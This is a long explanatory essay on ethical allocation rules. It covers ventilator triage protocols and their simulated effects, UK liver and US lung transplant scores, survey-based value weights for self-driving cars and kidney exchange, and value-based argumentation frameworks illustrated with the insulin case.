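A ventilator can go to only one person, so the hospital has to compare patients' chances of survival, which depend partly on how they have lived. *Frailty Triage* describes the worry, which it attributes to the philosopher John Harris, that patients are "doubly disadvantaged" if poor health has already harmed them and then also lowers their priority for treatment. In a 2020 article from the University of Sydney, the bioethicist Diego Silva argues similarly that because poverty leads to ill health, a rule that favours the patients most likely to recover tends to favour the well-off. This is a good reason not to call such a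 ranking neutral, but a weaker reason to abandon it, since a rule that saves fewer people overall may also save fewer poor people.

Counting life-years reflects the view that surviving for forty years is better than surviving for one. The 2020 Pittsburgh framework called considering only survival to hospital discharge a "thin conception" of the greatest good. Harris objects that a life's value depends on how much the person living it values it, whatever its length. Counting life-years also disadvantages people with life-shortening disabilities or diseases linked to poverty, so the 2021 framework treats a patient expected to live three more years the same as one expected to live thirty.

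Giving priority to the young is a different principle from saving the most life-years, although the two often agree. Suppose treatment would give a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old twenty more years each. The life-years are equal, but priority to the young favors the 35-year-old, who has had less life so far. On Harris's "fair innings" view, the two have equal claims because both are below the age, around 70 or 80, at which someone has had a fair share of life. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that an adolescent's death is worse than an infant's because the adolescent has already invested in plans and relationships, so on his view priority shouldn't simply rise as age falls. Using age also faces a legal obstacle in the United States, where Hermsen and colleagues report that many states removed it from their protocols after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights.

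Giving priority to the worst off requires deciding who they are. If they are the sickest, ventilators go to the patients least likely to survive. The 2021 framework counts the young as worst off because they have had the least life, and it also helps people from deprived areas by deducting points from their scores. It identifies those areas with an index of 17 measures, such as poverty and education, calculated for blocks of about 1,500 people. Staff can look up an address in less than a minute, but a rich resident of a poor block gets the deduction while a poor resident of a rich block doesn't. The size of the deduction is also hard to defend. William Parker, a physician and ethicist at the University of Chicago, asks in *Protocols for Scarce Resources Draw on Ethical Principles, Empirical Data* (2021) how many points a protocol should subtract.

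Silva would use a lottery to give every patient an equal chance. A lottery needs no forecast, so biased forecasts can't affect it, but it gives some ventilators to patients who will die even with one. Treating patients in order of arrival is less fair than a lottery. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Simulating crisis triage* that it can penalise people who lack transport, accurate information or trust in the health system.

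### What happened when researchers simulated the rules

*Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19* (Bhavani, Luo and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the choice of allocation rule matters, using the records of 998 patients in the Chicago area who had received ventilators, 62.2% of whom survived. The simulation drew two patients at random, gave the only ventilator to the one with higher priority, and repeated this until no patients were left. It assumed that patients who didn't get a ventilator died and that those who did had the same outcome as in their records. The team ran the simulation 1,000 times for each rule.

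The multi-principle rule resembled Pittsburgh's. It combined SOFA bands with extra points for severe existing illness and broke ties by age group.

| Rule | Survival | Reported differences by race |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest first | 34.7% | Hispanic patients 42%, Black patients about average |
| Multi-principle | 33.5% | Hispanic patients 38%, Black patients 29% |
| SOFA alone | 32.9% | Black patients 29% |
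| Lottery | 31.1% | no significant differences |

Youngest-first, the best rule, would have saved 36 more lives per 1,000 patients than a lottery. A rule with perfect foresight would have saved only about 43% of patients, because in roughly one pair in seven both patients would have died even with ventilators. Youngest-first therefore achieved less than a third of the possible improvement over a lottery, and SOFA alone achieved about 15%.

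Youngest-first also lowered survival among patients aged 80 or over, from 24% under the lottery to 2.6%. Among patients under 40, it raised survival from 40% to 76%.

SOFA did poorly because it is a weak predictor of death. Hermsen and colleagues studied 7,660 patients on life support at 22 hospitals and measured how often a score ranks a patient who dies as sicker than one who survives. Chance alone would give 50%. In the ten hospitals the team reserved for testing its models, the figure was 54% for SOFA and 51% for New York's three SOFA bands. Adding age raised it to 62%. SOFA predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but 5% did. Among patients over 80, it predicted 14%, and 31% died.

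Other simulations found similar weaknesses. In *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, following the guideline moved ventilators from patients with a higher chance of survival to patients with a lower one. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* found that two guidelines put substantially different patients in the lowest-priority group. A patient's chance of treatment could therefore depend on which guideline the hospital had adopted.

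A larger simulation supports the result on age but not the one on race. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) used 3,707 admissions in Rochester, New York, about two-thirds of them without COVID-19. With one ventilator for every two patients, ranking by ten-year age bands saved about 29 more lives per 1,000 patients than a lottery, compared with 13 for New York's rule and 8.5 for Maryland's. It also gained about 3,400 life-years per 1,000 patients, compared with about 420 for each state's rule. A hospital with similar patients would not have to choose between saving the most lives and saving the most life-years.

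In Rochester, every rule except the lottery gave Black and Hispanic patients more ventilators than White patients. White patients there were older and had slightly higher SOFA scores, whereas in Chicago, Black patients had the highest scores. A hospital can't assume that either result will hold for its own patients. Both simulations left out reassessment, when staff may take a ventilator from a patient who is getting worse.

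### The dispute over race and SOFA

*Rationing, racism and justice* (Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya, 2021) criticised "colourblind" ventilator rules such as New Jersey's and called for hospitals to monitor and report unequal effects. In reply, White and Lo (2022) defended the Pittsburgh framework, the model for New Jersey's rules, in *Promoting equity with a multi-principle framework to allocate scarce ICU resources*. They said their critics had described two of its four criteria, survival and near-term prognosis, but left out priority for essential workers and for younger patients. Both priorities would probably help Black patients. White and Lo also objected that the critics had no evidence for their claim that the rule would compound disadvantage.

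*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared Black and White patients with equivalent SOFA scores, using records of 95,549 intensive-care patients from 2014 and 2015. Among those with scores below 6, to whom the 2020 Pittsburgh framework gives top priority, 2.7% of hospital stays by Black patients ended in death, compared with 3.8% for White patients. In a severe shortage, the score would have wrongly excluded Black patients from the top priority tier in 15.6% of their stays. Creatinine probably explains part of this, because Black patients have higher average levels than White patients whose kidneys work equally well.

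The bias became clear only when the team compared deaths within a tier. Similar shares of Black and White patients fell into the top tier (66.9% and 68.0%), so comparing those shares alone would have missed most of the problem.

The evidence is mixed. *What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity* (Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt, 2023) cites a study by Gershengorn and colleagues that found SOFA about equally accurate across racial and ethnic groups, but argues that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Miller's findings also come from patients who fell ill before COVID-19 existed.

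In *Sequential organ failure assessment, ventilator rationing and evolving triage guidance* (2022), Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya agreed with White and Lo that hospitals should keep reassessing their rules, but held that new evidence showed existing frameworks to be unjust. They have the better case on SOFA itself. White and Lo were right that priority for the young can favor Black patients, as the youngest-first results from Chicago show. But the multi-principle rule used age only to break ties, in 15% of pairs, and Black patients still survived less often than average under it. That simulation gave no priority to essential workers, so it didn't test the whole New Jersey rule.

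The 2021 version of the Pittsburgh framework is closer to the critics' position. It states that SOFA is miscalibrated for Black patients, recommends LAPS2 over SOFA for that reason, and calls for an outside team to review triage decisions for unequal effects. Mikell and colleagues list further remedies, including removing creatinine from the score and reserving some ventilators for disadvantaged groups. Adding age to SOFA isn't enough to correct the miscalibration. In the ten hospitals where Hermsen's team checked its models, adding age lowered the predicted death rate for Black patients from 13.6% to 13.4%, but the actual rate was 12.0%.

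### The UK liver score

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, began offering most livers from brain-dead donors to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score nationally. Before that, transplant centres had more say over which of their patients received a liver. The score is a subtraction:

score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the same five years without a transplant

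Statistical models estimate both numbers from facts about the patient and the donor. The five years are the *prediction horizon*, the period over which the models count survival, so survival beyond that adds nothing to the score.

Suppose a young patient would live 25 years with a liver transplant and 4 without, while an older patient would live 12 years with one and 1 without. The transplant would add 21 years to the young patient's life and 11 to the older patient's. But a rule that counts only the first five years would give the liver to the older patient, who would gain 4 years in that period, while the young patient would gain 1.

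*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia et al., 2024) found this pattern when it applied the score to 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although both groups had equally severe liver disease by standard measures. Predicted survival after a transplant was nearly the same, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. Almost all of the difference in scores came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger.

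The short horizon is defensible because forecasts beyond five years are less reliable, and a patient who can live four years without a transplant may get another liver later. Attia and colleagues also report that the scheme reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list and made death rates more equal across ages. But the formula compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, rather than with a transplant next year. Many younger patients would have to become much sicker before they were likely to be offered a liver. A longer horizon would help them only if the forecasts were accurate enough, and Attia and colleagues warn that limited follow-up and biased waiting-list data may already make five-year forecasts inaccurate.

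### The US lung score

The American lung system gives youth its own points. From 2005 it ranked patients by the Lung Allocation Score, which took expected days alive in the year after a transplant and subtracted twice the expected days alive in the next year without one. The doubling gave extra weight to urgency. In March 2023 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US allocation policy, replaced it with the Composite Allocation Score. At launch, its 100 points were divided as follows:

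| Component | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Being hard to match because of blood type, height or antibodies | 15 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |
| Short distance and easy travel from the donor | 10 |

Each patient gets a rating between 0 and 1 on each component, which the system multiplies by the points available for that component. To choose the weights, the network's lung committee asked patients, clinicians and members of the public to compare the goals in pairs. It also simulated how different weights would affect transplants and deaths, so before choosing, it could see likely consequences that a survey alone would not have shown.

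The relative weight given to urgency and to survival after a transplant can change which of two patients ranks higher. This could happen if Jo rates 0.5 for urgency and 0.3 for survival, Kim rates 0.2 and 0.7, and they are equal on everything else.

| Points for urgency and later survival | Jo | Kim | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 20.0 | 22.5 | Kim |
| 33.3 and 16.7 | 21.7 | 18.3 | Jo |

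The order changes once urgency gets more than about 28.6 of the 50 points. Neither patient's health has to change.

The network's monitoring after the launch showed more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, while lungs travelled further. These figures compare one period with another, so changes in donation and in how hospitals preserve lungs may explain part of the improvement. Monitoring also showed that patients with blood type O were at a disadvantage under the new score. They can receive lungs only from type O donors, but patients with other blood types can use those lungs too. The network changed the blood-type points in September 2023, about six months after the launch.

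### Whether AI triage tools rank, advise or decide

The liver and lung scores rank patients. A transplant team can decline an organ for the patient ranked first, but it can't simply give that organ to another patient it prefers. A ventilator protocol also ranks patients, though a triage officer applies it.

Machine-learning tools for triage mostly advise clinicians. TriageGO, developed at Johns Hopkins University, recommends one of five urgency levels when someone arrives at an emergency department, and a nurse accepts or changes it. The level affects how long people wait, but it doesn't determine who goes without treatment.

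*Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine* (2025) reviewed 27 papers on AI in triage and resource allocation and found no prospective clinical study of an AI triage system. Researchers had run their models on old records, which shows whether a model would have predicted well but not whether staff make better decisions with it. The papers generally recommended keeping a person in charge and having the software state how uncertain it is. Staff may otherwise rely on it too much. If nurses in a crowded department accept nearly every recommendation without checking, they are no longer making the triage decisions in practice.

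Withholding ventilators from real patients to test allocation rules would be unethical, so researchers still rely mainly on simulation. Walsh and colleagues have built a platform that applies eight allocation strategies to 2,365 patients from New York's first COVID-19 wave and reassesses each patient daily. The strategies are all lotteries, queues or written protocols, and none uses a machine-learning model. The team will publish its comparison of the strategies separately.

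### Signs that an allocation score is failing

The clearest sign is that one group waits longer or dies more often on the list than others with equally severe illness. Reviewers should check both waiting times and death rates, because younger liver patients may survive the wait but become much sicker during it, which death rates alone would not show. They should also check treatment rates, which can reveal a problem like the one with blood type O before many people die.

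Hospitals with enough records can compare death rates among patients with the same score by race, sex and age as well as by disability.

Hospitals should keep a separate count of the cases decided by a tie-breaker, such as age or a lottery. If a tie-breaker settles half of all cases, it is the main rule, and the hospital's board should approve it as one.

A team can also rerun last year's list with slightly different weights or a longer time horizon. If moving three points from one component to another changes who gets a tenth of the organs, the committee needs a good reason for where it put those points. Frequent requests for exceptions are also a warning that the score may leave out something relevant, especially when many doctors make them for the same kind of patient.

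## Taking value weights from surveys and votes

Medical and engineering knowledge can't determine how many points a committee should give youth, or how heavily a planner should count the worst possible injury. One proposal is to let the public set these weights, as the designers of the US lung score partly did. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argues that citizens should have a say in which ways of sharing traffic risks are acceptable because they take part in traffic.

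The method has five steps:

1. Choose scenarios that involve a trade-off between values.
2. Collect people's choices.
3. Fit a model of preferences, which means finding weights that would produce the same choices.
4. Combine many people's weights into one set.
5. Apply the result to cases that nobody answered questions about.

### How an answer becomes a weight

Geisslinger built a survey to set the weights on the planner's Bayes, equality and maximin terms. Each question offers two ways to divide risk between two people. In one question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second person safe. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of a harm of 1, the worst possible.

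| Term | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes (mean risk) | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Equality (difference in risk) | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Maximin (largest harm) | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The options have the same mean risk, so mean risk can't explain a preference between them. Option A is worse by 0.4 on equality and better by 0.4 on maximin. According to the model, anyone who chooses it gives maximin more weight than equality. Nine such answers narrow down the possible weights, and the program takes the middle of what remains. If the answers contradict each other, it looks for the weights that conflict with them least.

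Among 247 participants, the average weights were 53.5% for Bayes, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7% for random answers, so they were clearly not guessing. But Geisslinger built the questions from the three principles, so people could not express a fourth. Participants disagreed widely about maximin, and most were men in their twenties.

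These weights also mean little without the scale of each term. The planner can raise the largest harm to a power γ, which shrinks it, but the survey questions used that harm unchanged, and nobody asked the public about γ. In the earlier example with three paths, a car using the survey's average weights hits the parked van if γ is 10 and crosses the centre line if γ is 20.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car in an unavoidable crash and asked which of two outcomes they preferred. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. (Researchers have since put the same questions to language models.) Each visitor judged 13 crashes, which varied nine factors. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021),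 in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, list the resulting preferences from strongest to weakest:

1. humans over animals
2. more lives over fewer
3. the young over the elderly
4. the law-abiding over law-breakers
5. people of high social status over those of low status
6. people of a healthy weight over overweight people
7. females over males
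8. pedestrians over passengers
9. staying on course over swerving

Countries fell into three clusters that differed mainly in how strong these preferences were. The Western cluster (broadly North America, Europe and the Commonwealth) more strongly favoured saving the larger group. In the Eastern cluster, the preference for the young was weaker than that for the law-abiding. The Southern cluster, mostly Central and South America and places once under French rule, more strongly favoured the young, women and the physically fit. A carmaker following these results would have to decide whether to sell different software in each region.

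Visitors had to favour one side. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option to favour neither in a study of fewer than 1,000 people. Hölzer reports that the share who wanted to save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to treat all ages equally. Support for sparing the law-abiding remained higher, at 53.1%. A designer who had taken weights from the original answers would have given executives priority over homeless people, which few respondents wanted when they could choose equal treatment.

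The evidence on saving the larger group is disputed. In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), the philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair cite Bigman and Gray as finding that 81.6% preferred to save more lives and 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and found the two figures reversed. If Hölzer is right, the book's most important empirical claim loses a main piece of evidence. A preference for equality would still be hard to apply, because a car that treats one person and five people "equally" might toss a coin or stay in its lane. Other surveys have offered braking as an answer. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes one in which people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this did the most good.

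The sample has problems too. Visitors chose to take part, could play as often as they liked, and were disproportionately men in their twenties and thirties. Savulescu and colleagues reply that about 490,000 people gave their demographic details, including many thousands from other groups, and that none of the six demographic characteristics reversed a preference. This supports the direction of the preferences, but it can't show how people who would never visit such a website would answer. Coverage was also thin in many places. According to MIT News, 130 countries supplied 100 or more responses, so roughly 100 countries and territories supplied fewer.

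### Asking about everyday risk

The Moral Machine also told people exactly who would die, while a real car can only estimate probabilities. Krügel tested how much this matters in experiments with 1,011 Americans and found that adding risk shifted their judgments gradually. In the standard trolley problem, 92% would divert the trolley from five people towards one. This fell to 91% when the five had a 1% chance of escaping, and to 49% when they had an 80% chance. With an 80% chance, both options lead to one expected death (5 × 0.2 = 1), so people who count expected deaths should split roughly evenly. The answers barely changed when the scene became a self-driving car passing road workers, with accident probabilities of 1% or less.

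Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, then used a scenario in which a crash was possible but not certain. They showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car travelling between two other vehicles and asked them to position it with a slider. The middle position made a collision least likely. Moving towards one vehicle raised the chance of hitting it, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

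On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, accepting a higher total chance of a collision to make a severe one less likely. The shift was small. When the self-driving car was empty, changing the passenger counts from two against one to three against one moved the car's position by about 2 of the slider's 99 steps. Participants who imagined themselves in the car chose similar positions. In a follow-up, 92% correctly said that the middle was safest, so confusion doesn't explain the shift.

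Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the work to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. The vast majority in every country again weighed severity against probability, and the balance they struck hardly differed between countries.

| Topic | Crash dilemmas | Everyday risk |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Strong preference for saving more, at least when people must choose | More distance from the fuller vehicle |
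| Own safety | People approve of cars that sacrifice passengers but would rather buy ones that protect them | Little sign of this conflict |
| Countries | Clusters that differ in strength of preference | Very similar across eight countries |
| People outside cars | Weak preference for pedestrians over passengers | No bonus for cyclists beyond their greater vulnerability |

Krügel and Uhl conclude that countries could agree more easily on how to share risk than on whom to hit. That is plausible, but part of the agreement may come from the narrower questions in the German slider task, which varied only the number of passengers, the type of vehicle and whether the participant was aboard. Many of the regional differences in the Moral Machine concerned age, sex and status, which the slider task did not vary.

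The German survey found no apparent self-interest, but this may be partly because it asked where the car should drive, not which car people would buy. In earlier research on crash dilemmas, people often approved of sacrificing passengers even when they imagined being one, but were reluctant to buy a car that might do so. They rated their interest in buying a car that protected them and their family at 50 out of 100, and one that might sacrifice them at 19. Accepting a tiny extra risk is also much easier than accepting certain death.

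A preprint of the German study shows how hard it is to keep such a sample representative. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, report that 4,104 people started but only 1,807 answered both control questions correctly and remained in the sample. Excluding people who misunderstand a task makes sense, but it may change the result. When the self-driving car was empty, participants who solved a trick question about the price of a bat and a ball gave more weight to the number of passengers, so the people who failed the control questions might well have positioned the car differently.

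### Combining people who disagree

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18 million Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people to build a voting system for new crash dilemmas. For each person, it estimates a weight for every feature of an outcome, such as the number of children or whether pedestrians are crossing legally. It then averages these weights across people into one model, which picks the highest-scoring option. Averaging in advance could make the decision fast enough for a car, which could hardly simulate a million voters during each emergency.

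Noothigattu and colleagues presented their system as a proof of concept. They prove that once the averaged model has replaced the voters, many standard voting rules select the same option, so designers don't have to pick between those rules. But averaging is itself a way of combining people's preferences, and it can disagree with a majority. Suppose two people prefer braking by 0.2 each and a third prefers swerving by 1. A majority vote selects braking, but the average favours swerving. The third person may feel more strongly or may just answer more consistently, and the two look the same in the model.

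Majority voting can fail to pick a winner, because every option can lose to another. Suppose a third of voters rank braking first, swerving second and hitting the van third. Another third rank swerving first, hitting the van second and braking third, and the rest rank hitting the van first, braking second and swerving third. Two-thirds then prefer braking to swerving, two-thirds prefer swerving to hitting the van, and two-thirds prefer hitting the van to braking.

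The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no clever rule removes this kind of problem completely. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's ranking always decides the group's.

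The theorem doesn't apply to averaging, because averaging uses the strength of preferences as well as their order. But averaging assumes that one person's 0.2 means the same as another's, and Harsanyi's argument also required this kind of comparison between people. Designers have to choose some method, and they can report how often a different one would change the system's action.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

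Survey weights have a more modest use in kidney exchange. Some patients have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible with them. An exchange finds groups of these patient-donor pairs whose donors can give to each other's patients, and its algorithm looks for the arrangement with the most transplants. If several arrangements tie, the software picks one arbitrarily.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used public preferences to break these ties. They asked 289 people to choose between imaginary patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). From the answers they estimated a score s for each of the eight types of patient, using a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

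chance that people choose i over j = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

If one patient type scores 1 and another 0.25, people choose the first type 80% of the time. The algorithm still maximises the number of transplants, but when several arrangements tie, it chooses the one whose patients have the highest total score. In simulations, this shifted transplants towards the patient types that respondents favoured.

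The survey can't reduce the number of transplants, so a mistake in the weights does less damage than it would in a score that ranks everyone. The scores are still easy to misread, because they measure how widely people agree, not how much they think is at stake. If two patients were identical except that one would live a month longer, nearly everyone might choose that patient, and the model would then give the two types very different scores. When tied arrangements differ in several patients, this gap could outweigh differences that people care about far more. A hospital would also have to check whether the law allows it to use age or drinking.

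### Answers that change and reasons that models miss

Many people answer the same moral question differently on another day. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney, repeating the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed more than 400 people over three to five sessions and found that answers changed around 6% to 20% of the time. The weights that best described some participants' choices also shifted, and the models predicted choices less accurately over time.

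Random slips don't cancel out, even in a large survey. If 90% of people really prefer one patient and 15% of all answers are slips, only 78% of the answers will favour that patient, so the preference looks weaker than it is. But someone who changes their answer after thinking about the case for a week may have found a better answer rather than slipped, and a survey that averages both answers gives the hasty one equal weight.

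Simple models also leave out much of how people decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-making?* (2025). They found that participants used different rules of thumb to simplify decisions about who should get a kidney, could change their minds, and sometimes lacked confidence in their choices. Suppose someone ignores age unless one patient is at least 20 years older. A model that gives every year the same weight will overstate how much a five-year gap matters to that person and may understate how much a 25-year gap does. More answers of the same kind won't fix this, because the model can't represent the rule.

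### Filtering public opinion

Even stable answers could be unjust. Savulescu and colleagues cite research in which people always gave priority to non-disabled people over disabled people, even when the disability was mild. Suppose 97% of respondents count a disabled patient's survival as 0.8 of anyone else's, and the 3% who are disabled count it as 1. The average weight is 0.806. Making the sample more representative doesn't help the disabled minority, because a representative sample reproduces their small share of the population.

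Savulescu and colleagues therefore want to filter preferences before using them. Researchers should first discard answers that depend on wording, question order or mood, and check stated preferences against behaviour where they can. Policymakers should then compare the remaining preferences with several established moral theories. Favouring women over men fails this test because Kantian, utilitarian and contractualist views all give reasons to reject it. Contractualists ask which rule people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Saving the greater number does better because utilitarians and contractualists support it, but the theories disagree about whether age should count.

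Paulo and Kirchmair adopt this procedure and add human rights as a tie-breaker. They argue that morality depends on both theory and what most people think, and that a policy is better supported the better it fits both. On age, the Moral Machine and the study with an equality option gave conflicting results, and utilitarians and Kantians also disagree. They therefore favour ignoring age, because the right to equality includes a ban on age discrimination in most jurisdictions.

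Hölzer welcomes the proposal but notes that Paulo and Kirchmair don't say how to balance popularity against theory, and that human rights may rule out some policies without determining which of the rest to adopt. Treating rights as a tie-breaker also seems too weak. A right that matters only when opinion and theory conflict would not protect anyone from a discriminatory rule that both supported. Applying rights as hard constraints before counting preferences would avoid this.

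Some critics reject the whole approach. John Harris called the Moral Machine work "useless" and considered it outrageous to decide who dies by such preferences. In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez object that the surveys pose the wrong kind of question. They see how an individual driver should act as a moral question, but which values should guide the software in everyone's cars as a political one, about a community's shared goals and how to achieve them. On this view, adding up individuals' judgments about a crash does not produce a collective decision about traffic.

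The political objection is a good reason not to treat a survey as the final decision. Harris's objection is less convincing as a reason to ignore the public, because moral theories give conflicting answers too. Savulescu and colleagues add that philosophers' intuitions are vulnerable to framing as well, so relying on them alone risks a "tyranny of the unusual few". Surveys are most useful where law and moral argument leave a range of acceptable weights. If anything from 20 to 80 life-years could reasonably count as much as one life saved, public opinion can fairly help choose a number in that range, but it shouldn't be used to justify one outside it.

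### What a reviewer should ask for

Before accepting survey-based weights, a reviewer should ask the team for:

- **The full questions.** Respondents should have been able to choose equal treatment, and braking where a car could brake. The cases should use probabilities and features that the system will actually have. A preference about age is no use to a car that can't detect it.
- **Everyone who dropped out.** The team should report how many people it excluded and why, and whether including them changes the weights. Someone who played 50 times shouldn't count 50 times.
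- **Repeated answers.** Some respondents should see the same cases again weeks later, and others should see them in a different format. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, for example, compared 3D animations with 2D diagrams.
- **Predictions of unseen choices.** The model should predict answers that the team didn't use to fit it. The team should also interview people whose answers fit badly. Geisslinger's survey invited 29 such participants to explain themselves, and none did.
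- **Results under other ways of combining people.** If the mean, the median and a majority vote lead to different actions, the team has to justify its choice. It should also show how each protected group would fare under the final weights, including groups too small to affect the average.
- **Worked decisions.** The team should run the finished system on realistic cases and show the results to a new group of people. Respondents who favoured "protecting the worst off" may not have expected the car to drive into a parked van.

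## Making a system argue from values

*Value-based argumentation* is a formal method that links each argument for an action to the value it serves and resolves conflicts by a stated ranking of those values. It produces a list of which arguments prevailed and which were defeated. A planner that uses survey weights instead of a ranking can report that one path scored 0.54 and another 0.91, but those scores wouldn't explain to an injured cyclist why the car chose as it did. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, introduced the method in *Value Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) and developed it with Katie Atkinson, a colleague there.

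### Building an argument and attacking it

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* gives a standard form for arguing about what to do: in these circumstances, do this action, to reach this state, which achieves this goal and so promotes this value. For example, a ward has one free ventilator, so staff should give it to patient B. This will put B on the ventilator and raise B's chance of surviving from 10% to 60%, which promotes saving lives.

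Anyone who disagrees can attack the argument with one of 17 critical questions, which fall into six groups:

| Subject | What the questions ask | Example from the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Are the circumstances, effects, goal and value as stated? | Is B's chance without the ventilator really 10%? |
| Possibility | Can the circumstances, action, effects and goal occur? | Can staff connect B in time? |
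| Alternatives | Would another action achieve the same state, goal or value? | Could another hospital take B? |
| Side effects | Does the action harm this value, affect another or block an action that would promote another? | C, who would gain more years, goes without |
| Legitimacy | Should this value count at all? | Does "worth to the community" count? |
| Other people | Could someone else's action lead to a different state? | Might B's family refuse treatment? |

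### When an attack fails

In the standard theory of formal argumentation, an attack succeeds unless some other argument defeats the attacker. Bench-Capon added the *audience*, which he defines as a ranking of values. Argument X defeats argument Y for an audience if X attacks Y and the audience does not rank Y's value above X's. An attack therefore succeeds if both arguments serve the same value, or if the audience hasn't ranked their values.

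Finding the surviving arguments takes four steps:

1. Delete every attack that fails for this audience.
2. Accept every argument that nothing now attacks.
3. Remove the arguments that the accepted ones attack.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no arguments are left to sort.

This method gives each audience exactly one answer, as long as no loop of attacks consists entirely of arguments for the same value. Facts outrank every value for every audience, so no one can win an argument by wishful thinking.

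### The insulin case

The standard example comes from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without more. Carla, who is also diabetic, is out, but she keeps insulin at home. May Hal go in and take it, and must he compensate her? Bench-Capon (2003), in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, sets out the arguments as follows:

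- **A (life):** Hal may take the insulin, because people may use someone else's property to save their own lives.
- **B (property):** It is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights. B attacks A.
- **C (property):** If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. C attacks B.
- **D (life):** Hal may take the insulin even if he can't pay, because nobody should die of poverty. D attacks C.
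- **E (property):** Poverty is no defence for theft. E attacks D, and A attacks E.
- **F (life):** Hal is endangering Carla's life. F attacks A, and C attacks F because Carla is safe if Hal compensates her properly.
- **G (fact):** Carla has plenty of insulin. G attacks F.

The surviving arguments depend on which of these are in play and on the value order:

| Arguments in play | Survivors if life outranks property | Survivors if property outranks life |
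|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, C | A, C |
| A to D | A, B, D | A, C, D |
| A to F | B, D, E, F | A, C, E |
| A to G | A, B, D, G | A, C, E, G |

The first row represents the view of the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Nothing attacks C, so C defeats B and A is accepted under either order. Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it.

George Christie, another legal scholar, did not want to insist on payment and added D. If life ranks above property, D defeats C, which leaves B undefeated. B still attacks A, but the attack fails because A serves the higher value, so Hal may take the insulin without paying. If property ranks above life, D's attack on C fails, and Hal has to pay.

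When life ranks first, argument B is undefeated even though Hal doesn't act on it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon distinguish such arguments, which people must acknowledge even though they don't follow them, from defeated ones. This distinction is a practical way to record a moral remainder. In Coleman's version, compensating Carla resolves her complaint, but in Christie's she still has one and is owed at least an explanation. A hospital could store the undefeated arguments for each patient it turned away.

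### When both sides appeal to life

F changes the result because it appeals to life, the same value as A. If life ranks above property, C can no longer defeat F, because C appeals only to property. F then defeats A, and Hal is not allowed to take the insulin. If property ranks above life, C defeats F, and A survives. So the argument for saving Hal's life succeeds only for an audience that ranks property above life.

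Adding the fact that Carla has plenty of insulin (G) removes this odd result. G defeats F under every value order, so A survives in both columns. If nobody knows how much insulin Carla has, G and its denial attack each other, and an audience that puts life first gets two answers, one if she has plenty and one if she doesn't.

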